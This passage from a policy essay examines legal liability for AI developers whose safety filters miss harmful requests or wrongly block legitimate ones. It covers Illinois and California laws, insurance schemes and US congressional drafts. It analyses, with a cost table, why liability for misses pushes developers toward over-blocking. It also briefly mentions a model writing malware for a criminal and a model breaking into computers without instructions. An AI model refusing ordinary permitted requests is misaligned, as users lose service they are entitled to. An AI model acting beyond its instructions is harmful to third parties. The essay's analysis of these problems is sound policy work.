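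That explanation is hard to accept, because the bill contains little besides the protection. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol only to qualify for it. The change still mattered in practice, because OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing another bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to follow a safety framework and undergo independent audits. Legislators passed the audit requirement that month with overwhelming support from both parties, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), and it has since become law.

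SB 3444 did not get that far. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, which is the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. The bill will lapse when the current legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

### Insurance

Insurance can give a developer a reason to repair an error before anyone sues. Suppose a filter's known error causes $20 million of compensable harm a year, and an insurer adds 10% for costs and profit. The annual premium would be $22 million. If a $5 million repair reduced the expected harm to $4 million a year, the premium would fall to $4.4 million, and the developer would recover the cost of the repair in about three and a half months.

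Hyperdimensional goes further and proposes setting prices by contract. AI systems acting for the developer and each business customer would negotiate how to share the risk of a particular use, so a florist would get more generous terms than a hospital. In return, developers would be protected from ordinary lawsuits. For catastrophes, it suggests a collective scheme like the one for American nuclear power, in which plant owners buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident.

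A reader replied under the essay that contracts do not settle what a careless developer owes an injured stranger, which the reader considered the central question. The clinic would not take part in the negotiation. Ball's plan allows contracts to include compensation for third parties, but the two companies negotiating have little reason to be generous to outsiders. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum, as many governments do for car insurance.

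Insurers generally expect applicants to disclose serious risks they know about, and may refuse to pay if an applicant hid one. This would encourage developers to disclose known classifier errors, but a victim should not lose compensation because the developer hid an error. Some compulsory car insurance schemes make the insurer pay the victim first and then let it recover the money from the driver, and a scheme for AI could do the same.

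Prices will also be unreliable for rare disasters. Ball acknowledges that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can price an error that produces hundreds of similar claims a year much more accurately than a jailbreak that might help someone make a weapon.

### Deliberate misuse

The clinic lost its money to a criminal, and many people think a developer should not pay for its customer's crime. One inexpensive design change can often protect all users from their own mistakes, but criminals are harder to design against because they look for a way around each change. They could also have prevented the harm at no cost by not attacking anyone. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2005, when it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

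Attackers often can't pay for the damage they cause. If an attacker with $50,000 causes $5 million of damage, making only the attacker liable leaves the victims with 99% of the loss. A developer can monitor its customers, ban suspicious ones and buy insurance. It could compensate the victims and then sue the attacker for whatever they have. But liability for a single attack could exceed what the developer is worth, even if its product does far more good than harm.

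Unlike guns, many protective classifiers exist to stop misuse. American courts generally do not excuse a careless defendant just because someone else committed a crime, if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that builds a malware filter has foreseen that criminals will ask for malware.

A sensible compromise would make the attacker liable first. The developer would be liable for the rest only if it knew about the gap and failed to use a workable interim measure. The developer should also have a defense if it proves that weaker models would have given the attacker the same help. Under this rule, the developer in the invented case would owe the clinic the full $1 million unless it proved that defense.

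### Why liability for misses leads to over-blocking

If a developer has to pay only for misses, it can reduce its liability by blocking more requests. The formula for Anthropic's safety margin still applies, but with only the costs that the developer itself pays. If M is its cost for a miss and W its cost for a wrongful block, it saves money by blocking any request whose chance of harm, p, is high enough that:

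p > W / (M + W)

If a miss costs the developer $1 million and a wrongful block costs it nothing, the cut-off is zero, and the developer gains by blocking every request that has any chance of causing harm. Even a request with a one in a billion chance of harm would cost the developer a tenth of a cent on average to answer.

Now suppose the filter receives a million requests a month. Of these, 900,000 each have a one in 10 million chance of being harmful, 90,000 have a one in 100,000 chance, and 10,000 have a one in 1,000 chance. A miss does $1 million of damage, which the developer has to pay, and a wrongful block costs the user $20. The table shows what happens when the law makes the developer pay different amounts for each wrongful block:

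| Developer's cost per wrongful block | Blocks if the chance of harm is above | Requests blocked | Total harm to users and victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Zero | 1,000,000 | $20.0 million |
| $1 | About 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | $2.1 million |
| $20 | About 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | $1.2 million |
| $2,000 | About 1 in 500 | 0 | $11.0 million |

Total harm is lowest when the developer pays what a wrongful block costs the user. Even a $1 charge prevents most of the over-blocking. A $2,000 penalty is too high, because it makes the filter so expensive to use that the developer lets every request through.

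A company that wrongly blocks its own customers usually loses business, because those customers can switch to a competitor. The incentive to over-block is strongest when the people flagged are not the operator's customers, such as the car buyers TransUnion matched with terrorists. American law strengthens this incentive for some services by protecting them from liability when they block objectionable material in good faith.

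Joint liability doesn't remove the incentive to block too much, because two companies that pay only for misses will both want a stricter filter. Kretschmer and colleagues even suggest that in content moderation, missing illegal content seems worse than removing lawful content. Insurance doesn't remove the incentive either, since an insurer has no reason to charge for wrongful blocks if nobody can claim for them.

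A negligence rule does better in principle, because a developer that has chosen a reasonable threshold owes nothing for the remaining misses and so gains nothing by blocking more. But this works only if courts count the harm to wrongly blocked users when they decide which threshold is reasonable, and those users will usually not be parties to the case.

Legislators could instead set a fixed payment for wrongful blocks. If one wrongly blocked user in 50 claimed $1,000, the developer's average cost would be $20 per wrongful block, the best figure in the table. Legislators could limit payments to known errors for which the developer had taken no interim measure, to avoid a large number of small claims.

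### California's AB 316 and the proposals in Congress

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). Labour unions supported the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

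AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. Defendants can still argue that their AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A bank that rents a fraud filter can't tell a California court that the filter made the decision by itself, but it can blame the developer for the filter's design. If the bank had known about the error for months, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law applies to wrongful blocks as well as misses, so it doesn't encourage over-blocking.

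Other American lawmakers moved away from liability for a time. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, the leading state bills left out that bill's provisions on developers' liability and focused on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Liability came up again in Congress in September 2026, when Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

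On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

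That wording suits a model that breaks into another company's computers without instructions, a danger Jacobs mentioned when she announced the outline. It would less clearly help the dental clinic. The developer could argue that the model did what its user intended, while the clinic could reply that the developer never intended the model to write malware for criminals. Legislators would need to specify whose intention counts. A wrongful block is even more doubtful, since a court might not regard a refusal as an action. In early December the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it.
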